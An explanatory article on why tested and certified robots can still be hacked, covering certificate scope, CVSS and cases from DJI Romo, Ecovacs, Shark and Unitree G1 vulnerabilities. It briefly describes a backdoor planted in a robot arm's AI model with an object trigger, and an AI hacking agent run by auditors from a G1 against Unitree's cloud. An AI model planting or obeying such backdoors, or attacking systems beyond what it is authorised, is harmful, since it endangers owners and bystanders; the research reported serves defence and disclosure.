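# Can a tested and certified AI robot still be hacked or disabled by outsiders?

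## What a robot's certificate covers and how outsiders get in

Outsiders can still hack or disable an AI robot that has passed its developer's tests and holds a laboratory's certificate. A certificate is a statement by a developer or a laboratory that a named version of a product, or a company's way of developing products, met stated requirements on a given date. Even if that statement is accurate, an attacker can wait for a later version, target a part of the robot that nobody examined, or try something that no test included.

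The question matters more now that robots are networked computers. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an overview from the Prague robotics institute CIIRC, describes a humanoid as a moving machine that combines sensors, network services, remote management and, increasingly, AI models. A failure can therefore endanger people and their surroundings as well as data. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who broke into robots to show that it was possible. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, who reviewed 89 studies in *SoK* (2025), knew of no major public attack on a humanoid at that time.

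### From the maker's servers to the motors

The survey *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers, while a survey by Surve and colleagues uses seven, from the hardware up to conversation with people. The parts that matter to an outside attacker are the maker's cloud service, the phone app, the radio links, the main computer, the motion controller, the safety circuit and the AI model.

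The cloud service is a set of servers that relay the owner's commands, collect data from the robots and send out new firmware, the software installed on the robot. Whoever controls these servers may be able to reach every connected robot of that model at once and replace its firmware.

The owner controls the robot through a phone app, which holds the credentials the cloud accepts as proof of identity. Stealing one owner's login should give an outsider access to only one robot. But according to a summary by the security company Aviatrix, the Android and iPhone apps from Yarbo, a maker of yard robots, contained the same login for all users and devices, which gave access to the robots' data and potentially control of the whole fleet. Aviatrix listed no public exploit for the flaw.

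Radio links such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connect the robot to its app and the cloud. An outsider within range may be able to listen in, or to send commands if the robot does not check who sent them. Giaretta and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Surve and colleagues, showed that SoftBank's social humanoid Pepper sent its camera and microphone streams over Wi-Fi without encryption.

On many robots, the main computer runs Linux and ROS (the Robot Operating System), a set of programs that the robot's parts use to exchange messages. An outsider with root access, which is full control of the computer's operating system, can read the cameras, install software that survives a restart, and issue movement commands that look as if they came from the robot's own planner. Sometimes outsiders don't need to break in. DeMarinis and colleagues, also in that review, found more than 100 ROS systems on the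 public internet that strangers could have controlled without logging in.

The motion controller turns an instruction like "move the arm there" into signals for each joint. An outsider who controls it can make the robot inaccurate or unstable, and the operator may see nothing wrong. In a demonstration, Quarta and colleagues altered the control code of an ABB industrial arm, and the status display still showed normal operation.

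Many industrial robots also have a separate safety circuit, with a small computer that stops the machine when someone presses the emergency stop or a laser scanner detects a person too close. The circuit is meant to work even when other protections fail, but an outsider who controls it can disable it and leave the rest of the robot running. The Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots acknowledged such a flaw in its advisory *PSA-007*. Robots shipped before June 2020 had default passwords on the safety computer, and an attacker on the robot's internal network could use them to disable the emergency stop. According to NVD's *CVE-2020-10276 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the robot still navigates normally, so the change is hard to notice before something goes wrong.

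In newer robots, an AI model turns camera images and spoken instructions into actions. Someone who can alter the model, perhaps before the robot's maker installs it, can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to control the robot or change its behaviour. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on a robot arm, which worked normally until a chosen everyday object, the trigger, came into view.

An outsider rarely needs to directly attack the layer that does the damage. Feng and colleagues argue that failures seldom stay in the layer where they start, and the emergency-stop flaw is an example. An attacker could use the default passwords only from inside the robot's internal network, but Mobile Industrial Robots warned that a different flaw could let an attacker in, and called the combination especially critical.

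### The words in a security advisory

A vulnerability is a flaw in design, code or settings (such as a default password) that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Each disclosed vulnerability can get a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. The catalogue holds one record per vulnerability so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*.

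Advisories usually include a CVSS score, which rates the severity of the vulnerability from 0 to 10. In current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or above is "critical"; the emergency-stop flaw scored 9.8. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database rates only the flaw's innate characteristics, and if the vendor publishes no details, it scores the flaw as the worst case, a 10. The basic score is therefore the same whether the robot works in an empty warehouse or a hospital corridor, and a high score is not evidence that anyone has used the flaw.

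Authentication means checking who or what is connecting, while authorisation means checking what an identified user or device is allowed to do. A hotel that gives each guest a personal key card but lets every card open every room has authentication without authorisation.

Yarbo's cloud service required a valid login but did not check which robots the login belonged to, according to *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), an entry that INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published in June with a CVSS score of 8.1. Anyone with a customer login could receive data from every Yarbo robot in the world and send commands to any of them. Removing the shared login from the phone apps would not have fixed this, because an attacker could still have reached every robot with one stolen customer login. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs* describes a similar case, in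 which about 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries accepted one owner's credentials.

For comparison, the current software on Universal Robots' factory arms has both authentication and authorisation checks. The company's *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment* lists separate passwords for administration, operating mode and safety settings to authenticate users, and locked screens that restrict who is authorised to change the network settings or install updates.

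### Safety tests and security tests

Safety means protecting people from harm caused by faults, accidents and ordinary misuse, while security means protecting a system from deliberate misuse. Feng and colleagues make roughly the same distinction, and note that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. They also warn that the consequences overlap in robots. Someone who fools a robot's laser scanner with a well-timed pulse of light has breached its security and may cause a collision, but a chance reflection could cause the same collision.

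Safety tests are very different from security tests. A laboratory can establish that a robot arm stops when it touches a person without learning anything about who can send the arm commands. The certificate listed in Universal Robots' *TüV Rheinland certification* covers two safety standards, ISO 10218-1:2011 for industrial robots and ISO 13849-1:2015 for the safety-related parts of control systems.

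Two robots "certified to ISO 10218-1" may have gone through quite different examinations, depending on the edition of the standard. The 2025 edition includes cybersecurity requirements, and in February 2026 the testing company SGS confirmed that a series of arms from the manufacturer Dobot met them, as Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported.

"Robots are only safe if secure," the robot-security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches says in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Safety tests do not capture this dependence because they assume that the robot has the software and settings its maker intended, and an intruder can change both.

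### Who signed the certificate, and what it is about

ISO, the international standards organisation, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. In everyday use, "certified" can also mean that a company vouches for its own product. The proper term for that is a supplier's declaration of conformity, and Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, advises against "self-certification" because it can be confused with independent certification. A supplier's declaration may rest on careful testing, but no outsider has necessarily checked it.

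Even an independent certificate may not cover the robot itself. A product certificate covers a particular product. KUKA (2026), a German robot maker, announced in July that its new controller and operating system had been certified to Security Level 2 under IEC 62443-4-2, a standard for the security of industrial components. A process certificate covers how a company works, for example whether it has and follows a procedure for designing products securely. TÜV Rheinland's *Cyber Security Management Certificate* (2025), issued to the automation company B&R under the sister standard IEC 62443-4-1, states that it "does not imply approval or certification" of specific product developments.

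One company can hold both kinds of certificate. Universal Robots has a safety certificate for its arms, and its *Cyber Security Management Certificate* records a security process certificate held by Teradyne Robotics. Neither document is evidence that a laboratory tried to break into the arm, though a buyer who sees a laboratory's name, the word "cybersecurity" and a picture of a robot arm might well conclude that one had.

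Some makers get a separate certificate for each subject. The humanoid robot Mornine has three from TÜV Rheinland, covering machinery, radio equipment, and cybersecurity and data protection, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). Separate certificates are more informative than a single one, provided the buyer checks what each one covers.

### Takeover, tampering and disabling

An outsider who gets in can take over the robot, tamper with it or disable it. In a takeover, the robot carries out the outsider's commands. In tampering, the robot keeps working for its owner while the outsider changes its settings or software, or uses it to spy. A disabling attack, technically called denial of service, stops the robot from working or prevents its rightful operator from using it.

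*I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, by the researcher bobdahacker, demonstrates a single flaw in the online service behind Pudu's restaurant and delivery robots. The service required a valid login but didn't check whether the robot belonged to that user. An outsider could therefore send other people's robots anywhere, change their settings and read the history of their calls. The researcher says Pudu fixed the flaw only after hearing about it from its own clients.

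An owner may never find out that a robot is spying, because it can do so without visibly misbehaving. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), two researchers reported that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree had shipped its Go1 robot dogs with an apparent backdoor that let anyone watch customers around the world.

Disabling a robot, however, can take very little interference. The ROBOTIS OP3, a small research humanoid, corrects its balance 1,000 times a second. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, which Surve and colleagues describe, competing tasks on the robot's processor caused microsecond delays that made the balance program miss its deadlines, and the robot fell over.

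The CVE catalogue counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, which correspond roughly to spying, tampering and disabling. A flaw that let a stranger drive a robot into someone would count mainly as a loss of integrity, which understates the physical harm.

### Three ways a certificate can fail to protect

Outsiders get into a certified product through a flaw the certificate didn't cover, a flaw the evaluators missed, or a later change to the product or its surroundings. The best figures on this come from products other than robots. Common Criteria is an international scheme under which laboratories have evaluated the security of chips, operating systems and other products since about 2000. An evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) automatically matched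 Common Criteria certificates against the US vulnerability database.

Under ISO/IEC 15408, the standard behind the scheme, an evaluation is meaningful only for the security properties that the evaluators examined and the methods they used. This can greatly narrow what a certificate covers. For example, a version of Windows received a fairly high rating in the early 2000s on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. Janovsky and colleagues also found that some makers of certified products responded to newly discovered vulnerabilities by arguing, based on reasoning in a report that the public cannot read, that these were outside the scope. Similarly, a robot arm can have a safety certificate that does not cover its unprotected network connection.

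Evaluators can miss flaws in functions that a certificate covers. Infineon's security chips were certified at high assurance levels, and one of their functions was generating secret keys. Researchers found that one of Infineon's certified code libraries produced keys weak enough for an attacker to reconstruct. Estonia had used the affected chips in its national identity cards. Evaluators can also miss flaws that are already public. Three years after its certification, one product needed an update to fix three vulnerabilities that had been in the public database before the evaluation finished. No laboratory can test every possible input, so evaluators will inevitably miss some flaws.

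Of the vulnerabilities that Janovsky and colleagues matched to certified products, 59% became public after the certification date. That figure includes both flaws the evaluators missed and flaws outside the scope of the evaluation, because the database records which product has a flaw but not what the evaluators were asked to examine. The matching found vulnerabilities for 362 of 5,356 certificates, which is surely an undercount, because the program could link only 13% of the certificates to a product name in the database. Stricter evaluation seemed to help somewhat, since products with higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average (a rank correlation of −0.28, where 0 would mean no relation), though hardly any fewer of them (−0.02).

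A certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. If a product goes from version 1.0 to 1.0.1, the certificate no longer applies, according to *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a page from the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF). Common Criteria (2004) gives examples of a changed product: a new release, a bug-fix patch, or the same version in a new operating environment. Robot makers have similar rules. For example, Universal Robots' *Applied Standards* warns that unauthorised modifications invalidate the arm's certifications.

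Plugging in a cable can be enough to change a robot's surroundings. Once a factory connects an arm that stood alone in a cell to the office network, outsiders can reach it more easily, even if its software hasn't changed.

An owner who installs a patch to close a security hole also takes the product outside its certificate. Common Criteria has a procedure for extending a certificate to minor changes without a full new evaluation, but those changes don't always repair the flaw. In one such update that Janovsky and colleagues read, the maker had apparently left the vulnerable feature in the product and revised the manual so that users would keep it switched off.

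## Connected robot vacuums: DJI Romo, Ecovacs and Shark

A robot vacuum with a phone app usually works through its maker's servers so that owners can start it and check on it while they are out. Many models also carry a camera and a microphone. A laboratory can test the robot thoroughly without examining the maker's servers, where DJI and Shark made their worst mistakes.

### How one customer reached 7,000 DJI Romos

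DJI, a Chinese company known for drones, launched its first robot vacuum, the Romo, in 2025. Early in 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to drive his new Romo with a PlayStation controller for fun. Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, reprinted from the technology site The Verge, reports that he used the AI coding tool Claude Code to work out how DJI's app communicates with DJI's servers, then built his own app that did the same. He extracted his robot's token, a digital key that identifies the customer to the servers, and logged in with it. This gave him an owner's access to roughly 7,000 robots in 24 countries.

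On 10 February Azdoufal demonstrated this to a reporter from The Verge. Within nine minutes his laptop had listed 6,700 devices and collected more than 100,000 messages from them. Each robot reported every three seconds, giving its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning, how far it had travelled and what obstacles it had met. He could reach over 10,000 devices if he included DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. The reporter wondered whether the AI tool had made the robots up, and asked a colleague in another country for the serial number of a Romo the colleague had just reviewed. Azdoufal used the 14-digit number to see that the robot was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he also had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

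The evidence is thinner for the most alarming claim, that outsiders could watch through and drive other people's robots. Azdoufal, who had gained this access by accident, said he had tried it with a friend. By the day of his demonstration, DJI had blocked that kind of access, and the reporter saw live video only from Azdoufal's own Romo. Gonzague Dambricourt, a technology executive in France, used a limited version of the app to watch through his own robot's camera before he had paired the robot. DJI later conceded that strangers could in theory have viewed live video. The access was therefore almost certainly real, but nobody has shown that anyone used it to spy on a customer.

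The Romo exchanges messages with DJI's servers through MQTT, a common protocol for connected devices. All messages go to a central server, called the broker. Each robot posts its messages under a "topic", and an app reads them by subscribing to that topic. The broker should have a list of which topics each customer may use. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, DJI's broker had no such list, so anyone who had logged in could read all the messages. Like Yarbo's and Pudu's services, it authenticated users but did not check what they were authorised to access.

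Encryption did not keep Azdoufal from reading the robots' messages. He complained that he could see them in plain text, and DJI replied that its robots had always encrypted their traffic with TLS, the standard that also protects web pages. Both were right, because TLS stops eavesdropping between the robot and the server, but the broker can read each message once it arrives, and this broker passed the messages on to the wrong person. DJI also pointed out that it stores Romo data, including that of European customers, in the United States. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre told The Verge that storing the data there does not stop DJI's employees in China from reading it.

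### Two accounts of the repair

DJI and Azdoufal disagree about who found the flaw first. DJI writes in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that a routine internal review found "a backend validation issue" in late January, and that two independent researchers reported the same flaw afterwards. Azdoufal doesn't believe that DJI found it first. The company's post contains nothing to confirm the January date, so the dispute is unresolved.

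DJI installed its first patch on 8 February. Shortly after noon New York time on 10 February, a DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the company had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, thousands of robots, including The Verge's own review unit, appeared in Azdoufal's demonstration. DJI completed a second update that day, and by the next morning his app could not reach any robot, even his own. The company then admitted that its first patch had missed some servers.

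DJI also gave two slightly different accounts of possible misuse. It told The Verge that nearly all the activity it identified came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". In its own post, DJI left out the exceptions and reported no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. Both statements can be true, but the one to The Verge is more informative.

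The February patches did not fix everything Azdoufal had found. He could still view his own Romo's video without entering its security PIN, and he knew of another flaw that The Verge considered too serious to describe before DJI had fixed it. On 17 February DroneXL reported that at least one flaw remained open and that DJI promised a fix within weeks. DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes*. The company confirmed that it had paid a researcher but did not say for which finding.

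### What the Romo's certificates cover

Three well-known testing companies had assessed the Romo. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists a certificate from TÜV SÜD under the standard ETSI EN 303 645, one from TÜV Rheinland under EN 18031, and a "Diamond" security rating from UL Solutions.

ETSI EN 303 645 is the European baseline security standard for internet-connected consumer devices. It bans shared default passwords and requires the maker to provide a public way to report vulnerabilities and a secure way to install updates. Other provisions cover stored secrets, encrypted communication and the deletion of personal data. Under a companion test specification, the maker declares which provisions the product meets and how. The laboratory then checks that declaration against the documents and tests the functions on the device.

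EN 18031 applies to radio equipment, which includes anything with Wi-Fi, and supports cybersecurity rules that the EU has enforced since August 2025. Its first part covers protecting networks and its second covers protecting personal data. Both require mechanisms such as access control, authentication, secure updates and secure storage. The maker lists what on the device needs protection and works through a decision tree for each requirement, and the assessor reviews the answers and tests the device. A maker can often carry out the whole assessment itself. Roborock, a competitor of DJI, declares on its sole responsibility in its *Déclaration de conformité pour l'UE* (2025), for example, that one of its vacuums conforms to both parts. DJI had TÜV Rheinland examine the Romo, so an outside opinion supports its claim.

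The UL rating is a private scheme with five levels, from Bronze to Diamond. UL Solutions' *IoT Security Rating*, the public record of a Diamond rating for a Roborock vacuum, calls the procedure "Marketing Claim Verification". The company claims a level, and UL uses a mix of assessment techniques to verify that the product has the security capabilities for it. DJI says that its rating involved an audit of the robot's compiled software and penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in. This was probably the closest the Romo came to a real attack in its 2025 assessments.

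DJI gives only a year, 2025, for each of the three certificates. All three predate Azdoufal's discovery, but DJI does not say when the flaw first appeared on its servers, so the flaw may not have existed when the laboratories did their work. Roborock's Diamond rating was valid for one year. If the Romo's rating has the same term, it will expire by the end of 2026.

DJI's list also does not show whether any laboratory examined the cloud service. sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026), an unsigned and very critical review of DJI's certificates, links the three certificates to two model numbers, CR8E and CR8F, which identify robots and not servers. The standard EN 303 645 covers how a device interacts with its online services but not the services themselves, and EN 18031 sets requirements for the radio equipment. So probably none of the laboratories had to check whether DJI's broker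 would send one customer another customer's messages. If so, the certificates were accurate both before the discovery, when strangers could reach 7,000 robots, and after the repair, because nothing they covered had changed.

DJI has commissioned more testing since then. It reports that TÜV SÜD found no flaws above low risk in a 2026 penetration test, and that DJI has dealt with the low-risk ones. But the test covered the phone app and the Romo P2, part of a second generation of robots that DJI presented in September, according to Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (2026). sUAS News points out that OnDefend, which carried out another assessment for DJI, calls security tests "a snapshot" in its own guide.

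A product change may protect owners better than another certificate. DJI planned to add a "Local Data Mode" to the second-generation Romo in the last quarter of 2026. The mode cuts the app's internet connection so that the robot's photos and videos of the home never reach an outside server, where a hacker could find them.

The certificates still raise the minimum standard. A shared default password lets an attacker into every unit of a model, and buyers cannot check for one in a shop, so it is useful that a laboratory does. Testing can also show which makers are careful about security. In 2025, South Korean government agencies found that a flaw in a Dreame vacuum could let hackers watch its camera live, and that models from Ecovacs and Narwal could let them steal photos, while Samsung and LG received high marks, according to The Verge. The agencies compared brands rather than certified and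 uncertified robots, so their findings support testing more than certificates.

### Ecovacs: strangers in American homes

In May 2024, strangers took over Deebot vacuums made by the Chinese company Ecovacs in several American cities within a few days, and used the built-in speakers to shout obscenities and racist abuse at residents. heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers* retells the cases from a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, which found that the problem mainly affected the Deebot X2.

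Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard his Ecovacs robot vacuum making sounds like a broken-up radio signal. In the Ecovacs app he saw that someone was using its live camera and remote control. He assumed it was a glitch, reset his password and restarted the robot. It started moving again almost at once, and this time he, his wife and their 13-year-old son could clearly hear slurs coming from it. Swenson later said he was almost glad the attackers had been so loud, since they could have watched his family in silence. In Los Angeles, someone used a hijacked vacuum to chase a dog, and in El Paso, someone used one to insult its owner late at night until he unplugged it.

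Ecovacs had received a warning months before. In December 2023, the security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke told a hacker conference in Hamburg that the four-digit PIN protecting the video feed was easy to bypass, and said they had informed the company before going public. The phone app asked for the PIN, but neither the server nor the robot checked it, so someone using other software could bypass it. Azdoufal reported that he could also bypass a PIN on the Romo.

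A weak PIN check does not explain how the attackers first reached the robots, and heise online does not establish which flaws they used. The article also mentions a Bluetooth flaw that worked from up to 100 metres away. However, the incidents took place within days of each other in cities far apart, which makes an attack over the internet more likely than one over Bluetooth from near each house.

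Ecovacs responded poorly. Its customer service at first refused to believe Swenson and repeatedly asked him for a video of the attack, and he says nobody there told him about the PIN flaw. Ecovacs later told ABC that it had fixed the bug, asked customers by email to change their PINs, and announced another security update for the X2 in November. Changing the PIN does little if an attacker can bypass it, and Giese considered the fix insufficient.

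CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published an official advisory, *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities*, in January 2025, more than a year after the talk in Hamburg. One CISA entry in the CVE catalogue, *ECOVACS HOME mobile app plugins do not properly validate TLS certificates*, cites the slides from that talk and describes parts of the phone app that did not properly check whether they had connected to the genuine server.

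Giese and Luedtke, now with Chris Anderson, later found more flaws. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* (May 2025) covers flaws in several older Deebot lines, including the X1 and the T10, T20 and T30 series. The base stations, where the robots dock, installed firmware without checking that it was genuine, so an attacker could send them malicious updates. This flaw scored 8.6 on the newest version of the CVSS scale and 7.2 on an older one. Two others, each scoring 5.3 on the newest version, came from encryption keys that an attacker could easily work out from the robot's serial number. By July 2025 Ecovacs had released updates for every affected device, and CISA knew of no attacks using these flaws.

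The baseline standards address mistakes of this sort. An assessor who follows EN 303 645 has to look at how a product updates its software and protects its keys. It is harder to say whether a certificate would have prevented these mistakes, because Ecovacs has many certificates but does not give their dates.

As of May 2026, Ecovacs' *Security Certification and White Paper* listed a Diamond rating from UL for 11 vacuum models, certificates under EN 303 645 for more than 40, and others for the EU's radio equipment rules and the UK's law on connected products. The page gives certificate numbers but no issue dates, and only a few certificates can be roughly dated from it. The Australian one, for example, refers to rules from March 2025, so it cannot be older than that. Ecovacs also identifies most of its robots by codes like DEX56 instead of the names on the box. An owner of an X2 could not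 tell from this page whether the robot had any of these certificates in May 2024.

Ecovacs has a privacy certificate from TÜV Rheinland that differs from what DJI lists for the Romo. Its stated scope is the "ECOVACS HOME app + server", so a laboratory can include a maker's cloud service if the maker asks. The certificate's main purpose is to help companies comply with European data protection law. Ecovacs says the assessment covers management, technology and implementation, but doesn't say whether anyone tried to reach one customer's robot from another customer's account.

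### Shark: a separate identity for every robot

SharkNinja, the American company behind Shark vacuums, gave each robot its own digital identity, a file that identifies it to the cloud service. (This file is also called a certificate, but it has nothing to do with laboratory testing.) This is good practice because the company can block one stolen identity without disturbing the other robots. However, the permissions attached to the identities were too broad. In July 2026, a researcher who goes by the name tokay0 showed that someone with the identity from one Shark vacuum could send commands to others. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the system to a set of private inboxes, one for each vacuum, in which one robot could put messages into all the others' inboxes.

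The researcher, tokay0, described the attack in a blog post called *No Shark is Safe*, which it4sec links to in *Hack one Shark vacuum & control millions of them*. The fullest retelling is The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026). An attacker first had to open up a Shark vacuum with the faulty permissions and copy its identity. The rest of the attack worked over the internet. The cloud service accepted commands addressed to other robots, and many of those robots had a function that ran any command it received, with root access. tokay0 bought a second vacuum of a different model as a target, took it over using the first one's identity, and watched its camera while it drove around. On the robots he tested, he could also access the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password, which the vacuum stored unencrypted.

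As far as anyone has demonstrated, the Shark flaw was worse for each robot than the Romo flaw because it gave root access. Azdoufal could use the functions DJI built for owners, whereas tokay0 could run his own commands on the robot's computer. A Wi-Fi password might also help an intruder reach other devices in the home. The only real limit was that an identity worked only within its own geographic region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which Shark's robots connect through.

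To estimate how many robots were open to attack, tokay0 monitored one region for 24 hours. He counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 of them, or about 44%, sent a type of response that he took as proof that the robot could run commands from the cloud. Many reports round this to 674,000. The figure counts robots that apparently had the risky function, not robots that anyone had broken into. tokay0 took over only robots he had bought himself, according to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), and Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence of attacks on customers.

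The figure may well underestimate the number of possible victims. It comes from one region on one day, and tokay0 thinks the true number is higher. It also does not measure how many robots an attacker could have started from. The vacuum that tokay0 used as a target obeyed outside commands, but its own identity had correctly limited permissions, so an attacker could not have used that identity to attack other robots. He wrote that it was even harder to find out how many robots had the faulty identities.

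It is also unclear how the permissions went wrong. The Hacker News reports that the target's firmware was several years newer than the first robot's, which suggests that SharkNinja had corrected the permissions for new robots and left the old ones unchanged. CyberInsider instead reports that the older firmware had the stricter permissions, and suspects that the company introduced the mistake later. If the first account is correct, someone at SharkNinja may have known about the problem for years.

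SharkNinja was slow to act on the report. tokay0 contacted the company on 1 March and sent the details ten days later. It told him in late April that it was reviewing the report, and in early July that it would give him a completion date by the 10th. When no date came, he published his findings on 13 July, without the scripts that would have made the attack easy to copy. SharkNinja patched the flaw a week later, according to *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026). The company says it has "completely addressed" the vulnerability, and tokay0 also records it as patched on 20 July, according to *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026).

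The repair was on the cloud side, so owners did not have to install anything, but they also could not have fixed the flaw themselves. Until 20 July their only protection was to take the vacuum off the Wi-Fi, which meant losing the app, the schedules and the maps. They would also have had trouble learning about the flaw from official sources, because when tokay0 published, it had no CVE number and SharkNinja had issued no advisory. He says the company had questioned whether a CVE number was appropriate.

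The Shark case shows what a laboratory would have to test to catch this kind of flaw, although it is not an example of a certified robot that failed, since the reports on it do not mention any laboratory certificate. Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester at the security company Finite State, told Rogerson that the attack combined weak protection of the robot's internals, excessive cloud permissions and a dangerous command function, each of which might have looked minor by itself. A laboratory that examines only the robot would see that every unit has a unique identity, and could reasonably count that in the maker's favour. To find the flaw, it would need to take two robots registered to different owners and try to control one with the identity of the other.

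SharkNinja could have found the excessive permissions more easily. The Hacker News notes that AWS offers customers an automatic audit that checks for this kind of overly broad permission and rates it as critical.

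## The Unitree G1 humanoid: new takeovers after the first repairs

The G1 is a humanoid robot from Unitree, the Chinese company that also made the Go1 robot dog. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) reports that laboratories and some police departments already use it, and BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* adds that China's army has deployed Unitree robots. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the G1 in demonstrations since September 2025, and the takeover they published in August 2026 worked on newer firmware than the first one did.

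### UniPwn: one key for every robot

A new G1 has to join its owner's Wi-Fi network before it can reach Unitree's servers. The owner sends it the network's name and password from a phone over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, their name for a flaw in this step.

The robot did not check the text it received before using it. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the flaw's official record, an attacker could send a malicious Wi-Fi setting that the robot would run as a command with root access. This is called command injection. The record lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, and *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) adds the R1 humanoid. The dogs and humanoids had the same flaw because all Unitree's models use firmware descended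 from the same code.

Unitree had encrypted the Bluetooth messages to keep strangers out, but all the affected robots used the same encryption key, and the key was part of their software.

A key protects a robot only as long as attackers don't have it, and an attacker can buy a robot and take months to extract its key. That key is useful only on the attacker's own robot if every robot has a different one, but if the robots share a key, it works on the whole product line. Once somebody publishes a shared key, other attackers don't need to buy a robot to get it. Replacing the key is hard because the maker has to get new firmware onto every robot, and any robot whose owner doesn't install the update will keep accepting the old key.

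UniPwn scored 7.3, which is "high" but not "critical". The score was calculated as if the attack had no effect on availability, although someone with root access could presumably switch the robot off. BeyondMachines lists three related flaws with their own CVE numbers, one of which scored 8.2.

### How one robot could infect the next

The attack could also spread, because a hijacked G1 has what it needs to repeat it on other Unitree robots: a computer, a Bluetooth radio and the shared key. Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could find others within range and take them over by itself, IEEE RAS reported. Malware that copies itself between machines is called a worm, and a group of hijacked machines under one attacker's control is called a botnet.

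Taking the robots off the internet would not stop such a worm, because it would spread over Bluetooth. It could only spread between nearby robots, though, so thirty G1s in a warehouse would be in more danger than thirty in separate homes. An infected robot could also carry the worm to another site if its owner moved it there.

Ten days after the disclosure, CISA rated the technical impact as "total" but answered "no" to whether an attacker could automate the attack. The assessment, which is included in MITRE's official record, doesn't explain the "no", and that answer is hard to reconcile with a worm. But two later demonstrations, one in Shanghai and one by the researcher Olivier Laflamme, suggest that Makris and Finisterre were right that infection can pass between robots, at least on a very small scale.

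### What the Alias Robotics audit could show

The security company Alias Robotics audited the G1 at about the same time. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes how the company took the robot apart, copied its complete file system, studied its programs and encryption, and monitored its network traffic while it ran. The shorter paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre combines these results with UniPwn.

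The auditors found a second shared secret. Unitree protected the robot's configuration files with two layers of encryption, and the outer layer used the same key on every G1 they checked. They broke that layer completely and the inner one partly.

The auditors' most widely reported finding concerns telemetry, the data a device sends its maker about its condition. Within five seconds of starting, the G1 connected to two outside servers, which the auditors describe as Chinese infrastructure. It then sent a report every 300 seconds without notifying the operator. On 9 September 2025 the auditors recorded ten minutes of this traffic and decoded the reports. Each was about 4.5 kilobytes and covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, the services that were switched on, and the load on the computer.

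Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They list no sound or pictures among the reports' contents. The G1's microphone and camera streams circulate inside the robot, where anyone on the same local network could intercept them, and the robot has software for sending video to a cloud service. But the researchers concede that their limited inspection could not confirm that these channels carried anything out of the robot. The summary of Mayoral-Vilches's longer report is less careful, and lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted.

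A 4.5-kilobyte report every five minutes averages roughly 120 bits per second, but the paper gives a rate of 1.03 million bits per second for the connection to the main server and doesn't explain the difference. Unless that rate was a brief peak, the decoded reports account for almost none of the traffic. At that speed, the rest could have been compressed video or a software download, and a longer recording might have shown which.

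Even a complete recording would not have revealed Unitree's intentions. A maker could have an ordinary reason to collect joint temperatures, such as predicting when a motor will fail. The paper's stronger argument is that the operator never agreed to the reports, which may breach European data protection law, and that Chinese law could require Unitree to give the state access to whatever reaches its servers. This is a good reason to keep a G1 out of a sensitive building, even without evidence that Unitree has spied on anyone.

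In a second experiment, the auditors installed an AI hacking agent on the robot's own computer and directed it at Unitree's cloud service. The agent mapped the robot's connections and looked for weaknesses. After the server refused an anonymous login, the agent prepared to log in with the robot's own credentials, but the auditors stopped it for ethical reasons. The experiment showed how an intruder could use a G1 as a base for attacks on other systems, but not that such an attack on Unitree would succeed.

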